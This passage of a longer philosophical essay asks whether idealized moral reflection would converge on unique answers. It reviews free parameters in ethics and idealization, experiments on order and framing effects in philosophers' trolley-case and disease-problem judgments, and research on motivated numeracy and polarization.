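Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics has many free parameters, which are quantities that a theory leaves open and that anyone applying it has to fill in. Even if two people became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, they could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

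Suppose Asha and Bram are both classical utilitarians and have a computer that can support conscious minds. It can run either a million minds in calm contentment or ten thousand in rapture, for the same length of time. Asha and Bram both know exactly what each state is like. Asha thinks an hour of rapture is worth 50 hours of contentment, while Bram thinks it is worth 500.

| | A million contented minds | Ten thousand enraptured minds |
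|---|---|---|
| Value according to Asha | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Value according to Bram | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

Asha chooses contentment and Bram chooses rapture. Each thinks the other is making a serious mistake. Bram's choice would lose half of the available value by Asha's estimate, and Asha's would lose four-fifths by Bram's. If moral realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect people like Asha and Bram to settle on the same figure. People share some preferences because they are human, but these evolved among familiar experiences and may be of very little use in judging experiences that nobody has had.

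A realist could reply that rapture really is better than contentment by some definite amount, and that Asha or Bram has misjudged that amount. Firth's omnipercipient observer, who can picture every experience vividly, might judge it correctly. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs if realism is true. But they expect the truth would then strike most people as strange, even alien, and that people might not want to act on it. This matters less for an oracle, which only has to give the answer, than for the administrator who has to carry it out.

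The administrator's question also contains a free parameter. Ruth ignores how long each patient will live and Tomas counts every year equally, but a judge could take a position between them. Suppose the value of saving someone with y years left is yᵃ, with a from 0 to 1. Ruth sets a = 0 and Tomas sets a = 1. The younger patient then counts for 60ᵃ and the older two together for 2 × 15ᵃ. These are equal when 4ᵃ = 2, so a = ½. A judge who sets a below ½ treats the two older patients, and one who sets it above ½ treats the younger.

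Judges with figures of 0.45 and 0.55 disagree about the drug even though their theories are almost the same, while judges with figures of 0.6 and 1 agree about it despite having quite different theories. An oracle can therefore give a single answer even if the judges don't agree on an exact figure, provided their figures all fall on the same side of the line. Moorhouse and MacAskill need much closer agreement because they believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Their argument against uniqueness is therefore weaker when applied to a choice between two patients than to the design of an ideal society.

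### Free parameters in reflection

People also have to decide how to reflect, including how to resolve conflicts between their preferences, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from their present values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over anyone else. One person might accept that conclusion, while another might take it as a sign that the reflection had gone wrong. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated agents likewise reached different equilibria when they had different habits for settling conflicts.

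Such choices are a problem even for an oracle that reports only what the administrator's own improved self would say. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that different reasonable ways of idealizing one person could give different results. He imagined a robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in a particular part of its program, so its designers could give it more knowledge without changing the goal. But a human being has no such separate goal, so the idealization has to turn a tangle of desires, intuitions and habits into consistent values.

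Suppose a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. The administrator has not read it and considers it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. To know what her improved self would say about the drug, the oracle has to decide whether that self has read the novel. Even if her improved self reads every book, the order in which she reads them could affect what she comes to value.

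Carlsmith considered several ways to choose the right idealization. One is to define it without using the person's own opinions, for instance by giving her full information. Full information would correct her mistakes about how to get what she wants, but it would not tell her how to weigh an intuition against a principle. It might also change her almost beyond recognition. Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who prefers an incomprehensible pattern of light to a world full of happy puppies, and he was not sure he should trust that version's values over his own.

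Another way is to let the administrator choose how she wants to reflect. But she may be undecided about that too, or her choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather. She also could not choose wrongly, since her choice would determine what counted as correct. Asking what her improved self would choose is circular, because what counts as improvement depends on which way of reflecting is right. Many procedures, including some bad ones, would lead the people who followed them to approve of them. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

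Carlsmith still expected some limits on what his possible ideal selves would value. He thought it unlikely that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, and he allowed that different procedures might agree. An oracle could use this partial agreement by answering the administrator when all her plausible improved selves gave the same answer, and telling her when they disagreed.

Realists reply that we can judge ways of reflecting by whether they lead to the truth. Carlsmith discussed the suggestion that people should use the methods of reasoning in ethics that work in subjects where they can check the results, such as physics and mathematics. He saw no clear reason to do so if there is no moral truth to find, but a realist does have a reason. But nobody can check directly whether a method that works in physics also works in ethics.

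Followers of Firth cannot make this reply, because they recognize no independent moral truth to test the procedures against. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a related problem for subjectivists, who think that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Someone who doubts that any values are objectively correct will probably also doubt that any way of reflecting on them is objectively correct.

### What the opposing view predicts

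If differences in starting values survive reflection, learning more should bring people closer on questions that depend on facts, but much less on questions that depend on values. Ethicists should agree about what each moral theory implies but disagree about which theory to accept, and more years of study should not reduce that disagreement. In the general population, knowledgeable members of opposing groups should be at least as far apart as ignorant ones. This should be true even where nobody has an interest or a group loyalty to defend, since the case for convergence already allows for disagreement where people do.

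If reflection is path-dependent, the order and wording of cases should affect trained people as well as beginners, and the effects should last after people have seen all the cases and had time to reconsider. Stable judgments would be evidence against path-dependence, but they wouldn't rule out disagreements like Ruth and Tomas's.

Deliberation should help Marta and Paul agree about how often good care relieves pain and how many dying patients change their minds. It should do much less to settle whether people have a right to end their own lives. The gap between the two sides might therefore shrink quickly at first, then stop shrinking even as people keep learning and thinking. If the order in which people hear arguments affects their conclusions, groups that begin with similar opinions and deliberate separately should sometimes end up further apart. AI systems with different training should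 also keep disagreeing when they have more time to reason.

Over the centuries, we should expect new moral disputes to arise about as fast as old ones end. Societies may still come to agree about many things, but trade, conquest and shared economic conditions should explain more of that agreement than argument does. Societies that have had little contact and live in different conditions should tend to settle the same dispute in different ways.

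## Whether training and reflection remove the effects of order and wording

If the case for convergence is right, order and wording should sway ethicists less than other people. Researchers have tested this mainly with short puzzles in which somebody will die whatever happens.

### The trolley cases and the disease problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the push version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In the drop version, the bystander pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor, dropping one person in front of the boxcar. Each action kills one person to save five, but most people accept diverting the boxcar and condemn pushing the hiker.

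Philosophers often explain this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of achieving it. Pushing the hiker is the means of stopping the boxcar. Harm to the person on the sidetrack is a side effect, since the five would live even if the sidetrack were empty. The drop case also uses harm as a means but involves no physical contact, so researchers can compare it with the push case to see how much the contact matters.

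The best-known test of wording is the disease problem, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981. Participants were told that a disease was likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option became "400 people will die". The certain option was favoured by 72 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second, as recounted in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021).

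Most participants in early experiments like this one were students, and many philosophers thought their own trained judgments would escape such effects. This is called the expertise defense. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that it rests on two empirical claims: that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's, and that they are less affected by irrelevant factors.

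### Philosophers' verdicts and principles

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside universities. They used trolley cases and two other kinds of paired case. In one, two people behave identically, for example by driving drunk, but only one has the bad luck to kill someone. The other contrasts doing harm with allowing it, for example snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus failing to offer one's own. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

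The trolley cases show how an order effect can arise. People who see push first tend to call it bad, then call switch about equally bad. People who see switch first tend to accept it but still don't accept push, and about half of them rate the two cases differently. The verdict on switch therefore depends heavily on the order, and the verdict on push much less so.

At the end of their questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several is better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that philosophers' answers depended on which case they had seen first. Of those who had seen switch first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who had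 seen push first. The gap was wider when the order of the moral-luck pair also encouraged the same pattern of answers. The doctrine was endorsed by 70 per cent of philosophers when both pairs were in the order that encourages people to treat the cases differently, and by 28 per cent when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a doctorate and a competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

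By this point every philosopher had seen every case. The two groups had only seen them in different orders, much as Ines did with the fire and the kidney, but they arrived at different principles. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers often use their skill to find principles for verdicts that order has already influenced. The philosopher Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that some philosophers recommend exactly this method of looking for a principle to fit one's judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel agreed that people can reach a true principle this way, but he was concerned that the philosophers themselves would not accept order as a good reason to prefer one principle to another. Both points seem right, and together they are a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a person can follow the method properly and still reach a result that depends partly on the order in which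 the cases happened to be presented.

### A larger study with time to think

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions under which the effects would shrink. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated the switch case and either the push or the drop case, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Each then chose between a safe and a risky programme for each of two disasters, a disease that threatened 800 people and a nuclear meltdown that threatened 600. One disaster used the "saved" wording and the other the "die" wording.

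Schwitzgebel and Cushman put half the participants in a reflection condition. At the start, they asked this group for considered answers and told them to think about arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it. After reading each case, these participants had to wait 15 seconds to see the question, and could then take as long as they liked. The median participant in this condition spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds in the other condition.

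Order again had a large effect on switch. Its average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which took it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Participants gave push and switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time when switch came first and 45 per cent of the time when push came first. For drop and switch, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. (These percentages combine philosophers and other academics.)

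Wording had an even larger effect. In the first disaster scenario they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of how many people would die, compared with 32 per cent when they were described in terms of how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no level of expertise that detectably reduced either kind of effect. About three-quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. Order affected each of these groups as much as it affected other philosophers. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases alike when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when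 it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons, so these figures don't show that order affects ethicists more.

The reflection condition also did not detectably reduce the effects, although it changed people's answers. Participants who had to reflect gave the two trolley cases the same rating 39 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the others. Thinking longer therefore led people to distinguish between the cases more often, but the distinctions they drew still depended on the order.

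These results do not rule out a moderate benefit from training. On the trolley pairs, the order effect was slightly smaller among philosophers than among other academics, though not significantly so (p = .08). Measured in log odds, the confidence interval includes an effect among philosophers less than half as large as the other academics', but it excludes no order effect among philosophers. On the disasters, the philosophers' framing effect was if anything a little larger.

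Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate their earlier finding about principles. In the new study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing switch first, and 62 per cent after seeing push or drop first. But half the participants had been told to reflect, everyone had worked through the disasters in between, and a third of the philosophers already knew about research of this kind. Only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones and did not know of that research. Order made almost no difference among them, but the confidence interval ran from 26 points in one direction to 23 in the other, which does not rule out the original gap of 16 points. Still, the earlier finding was the best evidence that order affects the conclusions people reach through reflection, as well as the verdicts they give along the way, and it now looks much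 less secure.

By the second disaster, each participant had seen both wordings. The odds ratios in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's model imply that roughly 60 per cent of all participants chose the risky programme this time, whichever wording they were given. Perhaps seeing both wordings helped people recognise that they were equivalent. Or perhaps people tried to be consistent with their first answer, and this happened to cancel the effect of the new wording. For example, someone who chose the risky programme when the options were described in terms of deaths might choose it again when they were described in terms of rescues, to avoid a contradiction. We would need to ask the same people a third time to find out which explanation is right.

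The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the two wordings may not mean the same thing to people, who may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the safe programme in the first wording and the risky one in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on answers about both disasters, and that experts on framing effects should have known the numbers were exact.

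### How many people would answer differently

The 21-point gap between 24 and 45 per cent may understate how many people's answers depended on order. Each participant saw the cases in only one order, so the gap measures only the net effect. If order shifted some answers against the trend, those shifts would have cancelled out others that went with it.

The share of people who would answer differently in the other order must still lie between 21 and 69 per cent. Suppose c per cent of people would rate push and switch alike only if switch came first. Then c + 21 per cent must do so only if push came first, to produce the gap, and 21 + 2c per cent would answer differently in the other order. Since only 24 per cent rated the cases alike when switch came first, c lies between 0 and 24.

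| Percentage of people who would rate push and switch | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| alike in either order | 24 | 0 |
| alike only if push came first | 21 | 45 |
| alike only if switch came first | 0 | 24 |
| differently in either order | 55 | 31 |
| **Total whose answer depends on order** | **21** | **69** |

For the philosophers' choices about disasters, the gap between 79 and 32 per cent is 47 points. Let c now be the percentage who would take the risk only in the "saved" wording. These people would play safe in the "die" wording, and only 21 per cent of philosophers did that, so c is at most 21. At least 47 per cent of philosophers, and at most 89 per cent, would therefore have chosen differently in the other wording. (Sampling error would widen both ranges a little.)

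In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) argues that most moral judgments survive reframing. She was replying to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who holds that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without further support. In experiments on order and wording, she treated the difference between the groups as the chance that a participant's judgment depended on the frame. In one experiment, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, participants compared two versions of a story about a man who lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. The buyer was a friend in one version and a stranger in the other. In one order, 88 per cent of participants said lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66 per cent in the other order. Demaree-Cotton infers a 78 per cent chance that a given participant would have said the same in either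 order. Across the experiments that found an effect, this chance averaged about 80 per cent.

This method gives the smallest possible number of changes. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody moves against the trend, which is plausible for many frames but the experiments cannot confirm it. McDonald and colleagues criticize the inference for this sort of reason, and because an average does not show how people differ. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise argue that researchers cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects unless they also show the same people more than one frame. But the assumption matters less when nearly everyone in one condition gives the same answer. In the car example, the same calculation as before gives between 22 and 46 per cent who would change their answer, so most people would keep theirs even in the worst case.

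Demaree-Cotton also left out experiments that asked people what they would choose rather than what was morally right, which excludes the original disease problem. She thinks judgments about everyday wrongs are probably steadier than judgments about dilemmas because people hold them more strongly. For example, the order in which people read cases is unlikely to change their view of torturing a child. This is a good reason not to distrust moral judgment in general, but it is less reassuring for the administrator, who faces a dilemma and has to make a choice.

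A judgment that survives one reframing might not survive several. If three independent frames each had a 20 per cent chance of determining someone's answer, the chance that none did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Demaree-Cotton knew of no research on whether frames combine like this. James Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions, framing can change how strong those intuitions are. This could matter as much as a change of verdict for someone seeking reflective equilibrium, since the strength of an intuition helps to decide whether they give up the intuition or the principle it conflicts with.

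McDonald and colleagues give the best estimate of how large framing effects usually are. They combined results from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, in which the same moral options were described in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments that showed different wordings to different people, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). On a question that divides people about evenly, this is roughly the difference between 60 and 40 per cent choosing an option. But journals are more likely to publish striking results, and McDonald and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak effects were missing. When they corrected for this, the average fell to 0.22, or roughly the difference between 54 and 46 per cent.

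Effects vary considerably around such averages. On the same scale, the gap between 79 and 32 per cent among philosophers is about 1.1, twice the uncorrected average. Missing studies cannot explain a gap that size in a sample of 475 philosophers. The disease problem may simply produce unusually large effects. McDonald and colleagues found larger effects for its original version than for other scenarios, but the difference was small (0.55 against 0.46). They found no significant difference between life-and-death questions and others, or between students and non-students.

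The philosopher Joshua May has argued that framing effects do not undermine moral beliefs, because they change only a minority of judgments and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute his estimates and add that the effects would be a problem even if they were as small as he claims. How serious the problem is depends on what the judgment is used for. A 20 per cent chance that the wording determined an answer may be tolerable when someone is forming an opinion about a story, but not when a hospital is deciding whom to treat.

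### Where experts may do better

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested only a few effects, and philosophers might resist others. So Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on ethicists and laypeople. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people. A man on a pier can divert it by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether he should make the noise. The question described the result either as the five swimmers being saved or as the fisherman being killed. Other scenarios included a version of the disease problem and a test for the decoy effect, in which an extra option makes an existing one look better.

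Across all five scenarios combined, framing affected both ethicists and laypeople. The effect was smaller among ethicists, but the difference was not significant. Both groups showed a significant effect in the disease problem, but only laypeople did in the shark scenario, which Horvath and Wiegmann regard as a genuine advantage for ethicists.

The philosophers' advantage over laypeople is uncertain, because a significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. In reply to a question from Schwitzgebel, Wiegmann said that the results were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and that the laypeople's effect in the shark scenario would not be significant after correction. Wiegmann still expected it to replicate. Horvath and Wiegmann think the findings offer little support for the expertise defense even if the advantage is real, because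 philosophers cannot tell by introspection which biases they resist. At most, the defense could apply to particular biases in particular circumstances, once experiments have identified them.

Horvath and Wiegmann also cast doubt on some evidence against philosophers' expertise. Tobia and colleagues had asked philosophers and students whether a traveller is obliged to shoot one captive to stop soldiers from killing twenty. Among philosophers, 36 per cent said yes when the traveller was "you" and 9 per cent when he was "Jim". Among students, the figures were 19 and 53 per cent. If real, this would suggest that training reverses a bias without removing it. But Tobia and colleagues had only 62 philosophers and 40 students, and Horvath and Wiegmann, who found no significant effect of this kind in either group, think it probably does not exist.

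Order effects also seem to follow a pattern. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order affects only judgments about acts that people normally accept, and only when an act that people normally reject comes immediately before. This fits the finding that judgments about switch shifted more than judgments about push, although judgments about push also shifted slightly in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger sample. If the pattern holds, order affects a limited set of judgments in a predictable direction, and an adviser who knew this could try to correct for it.

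Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* raises a further problem with comparing philosophers and laypeople. The standard cases are familiar to philosophers but new to most other people, so a philosopher could just remember a verdict that a layperson has to work out. This makes the 2012 results more puzzling, because the order of a questionnaire should not change what someone remembers thinking. One explanation is that many philosophers had never settled on a verdict. But in 2015, those who said they had a stable opinion showed order effects as large as everyone else's. They may have been wrong about how stable their opinions were, or may have meant something looser, such as that they usually leaned one way.

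### Changes from one week to the next

People's moral judgments also change even when the order and wording stay almost the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and rate them again in the same order six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.66.

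On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed. Most of these changes were small, but 14 per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. Those ratings moved by an average of three and a half points. More than half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one of the six dilemmas. The reversal rate ranged from 8 per cent for a dilemma about transplanting organs to 20 per cent for one about gas.

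Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited all participants back for a third round to test whether changes of mind came from good reasons, since such changes should mostly last. But people who had changed their rating of a dilemma between the first two rounds were more likely to change again. Measures of open-mindedness and reflectiveness were poor predictors of who would change. Nearly half of the participants said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas between sessions, but only 16 per cent said that this had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

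Some of this is probably measurement error. People filling in an online questionnaire for a dollar may answer carelessly, or click on 3 one week and 5 the next while feeling much the same about the case. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found correlations similar to those for the dilemmas in other questionnaires about morality, including ones that ask about general principles.

Demaree-Cotton wondered whether framing affects a fifth of everyone's judgments or all the judgments of a fifth of people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did not vary the frame, but they found that many people changed their judgments on a few dilemmas, rather than a few people changing on all of them. And if one judgment in seven reverses within a week for no apparent reason, someone who answers differently when the wording changes might also have done so if the wording had stayed the same. Experiments that show people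 both frames therefore need a comparison group that sees the same frame twice.

Random fluctuation also threatens uniqueness less than path-dependence does. If Ines favours the younger patient on most days and the older patients on a few, an oracle could reasonably report the view she holds on most days. But if each route leads her to a different settled opinion, the oracle has no usual view to report.

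### Whether fifteen seconds is enough

Fifteen seconds is not long enough to reach reflective equilibrium. The wait was only a minimum, and participants in the reflection condition took about twice as long as the others, but even they spent only a minute or two on each case. They worked alone, with nobody to point out an inconsistency. They also rated each trolley case as they came to it, so those who saw switch first judged it before they knew what the next case would be. If people rate switch differently after push, that may partly reflect something they learned from push. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment tested only whether a short pause and some good advice protect a first judgment from the effects of order and wording, and apparently they don't.

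The philosophers' training is a better test of long reflection than the delay is. Many of them had known the trolley problem for years, and some had taught it or written about it, yet the self-described experts showed no sign that long familiarity with the arguments had reduced the effects of order. A defender of convergence could answer that some of these philosophers may have known the problem without working through it. A philosopher of language, for example, may remember it from a graduate seminar but never have tried to decide what to think. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that order would sway a philosopher like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most important papers on the subject. There are too few such people for an experiment, and their opinions may also depend on the order in which they first met the cases. Michael Otsuka has suggested that many of his colleagues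 accept diverting the trolley in one well-known variant only because Thomson introduced it alongside switch. When he presented a similar case to his students after one like push, most of those who gave an opinion rejected it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relation between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they reach.

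In a more direct test, the experimenter would assign philosophers to see the cases in different orders, then show them all the cases side by side, explain how order usually affects people, and let them revise their answers over several weeks. If the groups still differed at the end, the order would have had a lasting effect. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel replied that the information might help them correct for the order, or might make them more anxious to be consistent with their earlier answers, which he thinks is part of what causes the effect.

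Comparing cases side by side can change how people judge them. In six studies with 719 participants, Sager and coauthors asked about killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together, presumably because they could more easily compare the number of lives saved. An ideal judge would surely compare the cases, so at least some of the differences that experimenters produce by showing cases one at a time should disappear.

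But comparing answers doesn't always show which one to keep. A philosopher who notices that she has been treating push and switch differently for no good reason can become consistent by accepting both or by rejecting both. In the disease problem, she can see that the two wordings describe the same programmes and still not know whether to take the risk. Schwitzgebel similarly wrote in his reply that even if philosophers' answers became stable once they knew about order effects, the answers they reached might have nothing to do with the moral truth.

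## Whether knowledge and reasoning skill drive opposing groups apart

An ideal judge would know more and reason better than anyone alive. If knowledge and reasoning bring people together, the best-informed and most skilled reasoners in opposing groups should disagree least. In the best-known experiment on this question, people who were good with numbers disagreed more than people who were not.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

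Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary study. Some participants read about a new skin cream that researchers had given to one group of patients with a rash but not to another. A table showed how many patients in each group got better or worse, without totals or percentages. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, reprint the numbers from one version.

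| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. The right way to tell is to compare proportions. About 75 per cent of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with about 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Many people look only at the top row, see that 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works, ignoring the patients who recovered without it. Others look only at the first column and compare the 223 recoveries with the cream to the 107 without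 it. But more than twice as many patients used the cream, so we would expect more recoveries among them even if it did nothing.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were for cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were for cities where crime fell or rose. For each topic, some participants saw the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

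Kahan and colleagues wanted to know why Americans disagree about facts such as the effect of gun laws. One possible explanation is that many people do not understand scientific evidence. If so, people with more numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers) should be less divided. Another is that people protect their standing in a group by believing what its other members believe. Numerate people might then be more divided, because they would be better at defending those beliefs. The hypothesis that they use their skill this way is called motivated numeracy.

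Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. On the skin cream, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. Among the most numerate, who got at least seven out of nine questions right on a numeracy test, 75 per cent read the table correctly. On the gun ban, only 57 per cent of the most numerate did. Liberals did better when the table showed that a ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it showed that a ban increased it.

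Kahan and colleagues estimated the size of this gap with a statistical model. Among people who got three numeracy questions right, those whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those on the other side. Among people who got seven right, the gap was 45 points. It widened mainly because numerate people did better when the correct answer suited them. In those cases, numerate liberals were 32 points more likely to find it than less numerate liberals, and the difference among conservatives was 21 points. When the correct answer did not suit them, the differences were 11 and 3 points, neither of which was statistically significant. Numerate people seem to have seen through the misleading counts mostly when those counts pointed to a conclusion they disliked.

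The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 points had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36. Kahan and colleagues also compared people who already differed in numeracy, and did not make anyone more numerate, so numeracy may not be the cause of the division. For example, numerate people might follow politics more closely, and their interest in politics might divide them instead.

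### Why skill might make people more partisan

Kahan and colleagues argue that it can make sense for people to reason this way. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about gun laws does almost no harm, because one person's opinion is very unlikely to change the law. But someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues about guns may lose their trust, or even a job. Individuals may therefore be best off believing what their group believes, whatever the evidence, and clever people should be especially good at holding on to that belief.

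Kahan and colleagues think very few factual questions work like this. They expect people with more scientific understanding to make better decisions on questions that do not divide Americans along party lines, such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the case for convergence, which already allows for exceptions where people have a group loyalty to defend. Such loyalty would not sway an ideal judge, who would have no reason to fear losing friends.

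Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, go further and argue that the mechanism Kahan describes involves no motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence a weight that serves some purpose other than finding the truth. But suppose a numerate conservative glances at the table and thinks it shows that the ban reduced crime. She dislikes this conclusion, so she works out the proportions, and does so correctly. If her first glance had suggested that the ban increased crime, she would have stopped there. She chooses when to reason, but she reasons well when she does. This is much more hopeful for uniqueness, because someone who stops too soon can correct the mistake by reasoning further, and an ideal judge would always do so.

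### Education and contested science

Kahan's participants had to interpret a table they had never seen before. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked instead at beliefs people already held, using the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of adults in the United States. According to their university, Carnegie Mellon, these beliefs concerned stem cell research, the big bang, human evolution, climate change, genetically modified foods and nanotechnology. They measured education by people's highest degree, the science classes they had taken and their knowledge of general scientific facts.

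Drummond and Fischhoff found that people's beliefs about stem cells, the big bang and evolution correlated with their politics and religion, and that their beliefs about climate change correlated with their politics. On all four topics, these divides were wider among people with more education and scientific knowledge. They did not find this pattern for genetically modified foods, which are controversial for other reasons. They suggest that scientific knowledge may help people defend positions they hold for non-scientific reasons.

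These results are the opposite of what the case for convergence predicts, and they concern real disputes. But a survey can make educated people look more divided even if education changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 80 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of the other would accept some claim if they thought about it. Educated people have all thought about it, so the gap between the parties is 40 points among them. A quarter of less educated people have no opinion and accept or reject the claim at random, so the figures are 72.5 and 42.5 per cent and the gap is 30 points. The educated people are further apart only because more of them have an opinion. This may not explain Drummond and Fischhoff's results, but to find out we would need to follow the same people as they learned more.

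There is also contrary evidence about climate change. *LLM-Supported Content Analysis of Motivated Reasoning on Climate Change* (2025) lists a 2022 US national study by Fischer, Huff and Said, whose title includes the phrase "no evidence for science literacy driving motivated reasoning". People with more scientific knowledge can disagree more without using that knowledge to protect their beliefs.

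### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Connor and colleagues list four early attempts as successful. Kahan and Peters themselves ran one with 1,596 participants. Washburn and Skitka tested 1,347 people on several topics, including health care and same-sex marriage. Khanna and Sood ran three studies about gun laws, and Nurse and Grant tested 504 Australians on climate change. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported an early failure. It found that people favoured welcome answers, but did not find that numerate people did so more. This is weak evidence because the study had only 55 participants.

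Ballarini and Sloman's result involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether people read a table more accurately when they like what it shows, and the other is whether this bias grows with numeracy. Only a bias that grows with numeracy would suggest that better reasoners are further apart.

In their own study, Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people, most of them British. Some read a table about the skin cream, and the others read one about whether a stricter entry policy had reduced radicalization among recent immigrants. People's politics affected how well they read the entry policy table, so Connor and colleagues say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect. But they found no sign that the bias was larger among numerate people. Numerate people on opposite sides were also no closer together than less numerate people were. The study ran out of money before reaching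 its planned 1,600 participants, so it could have missed a small difference. All the participants had also spent about ten minutes researching their topic online before they saw the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

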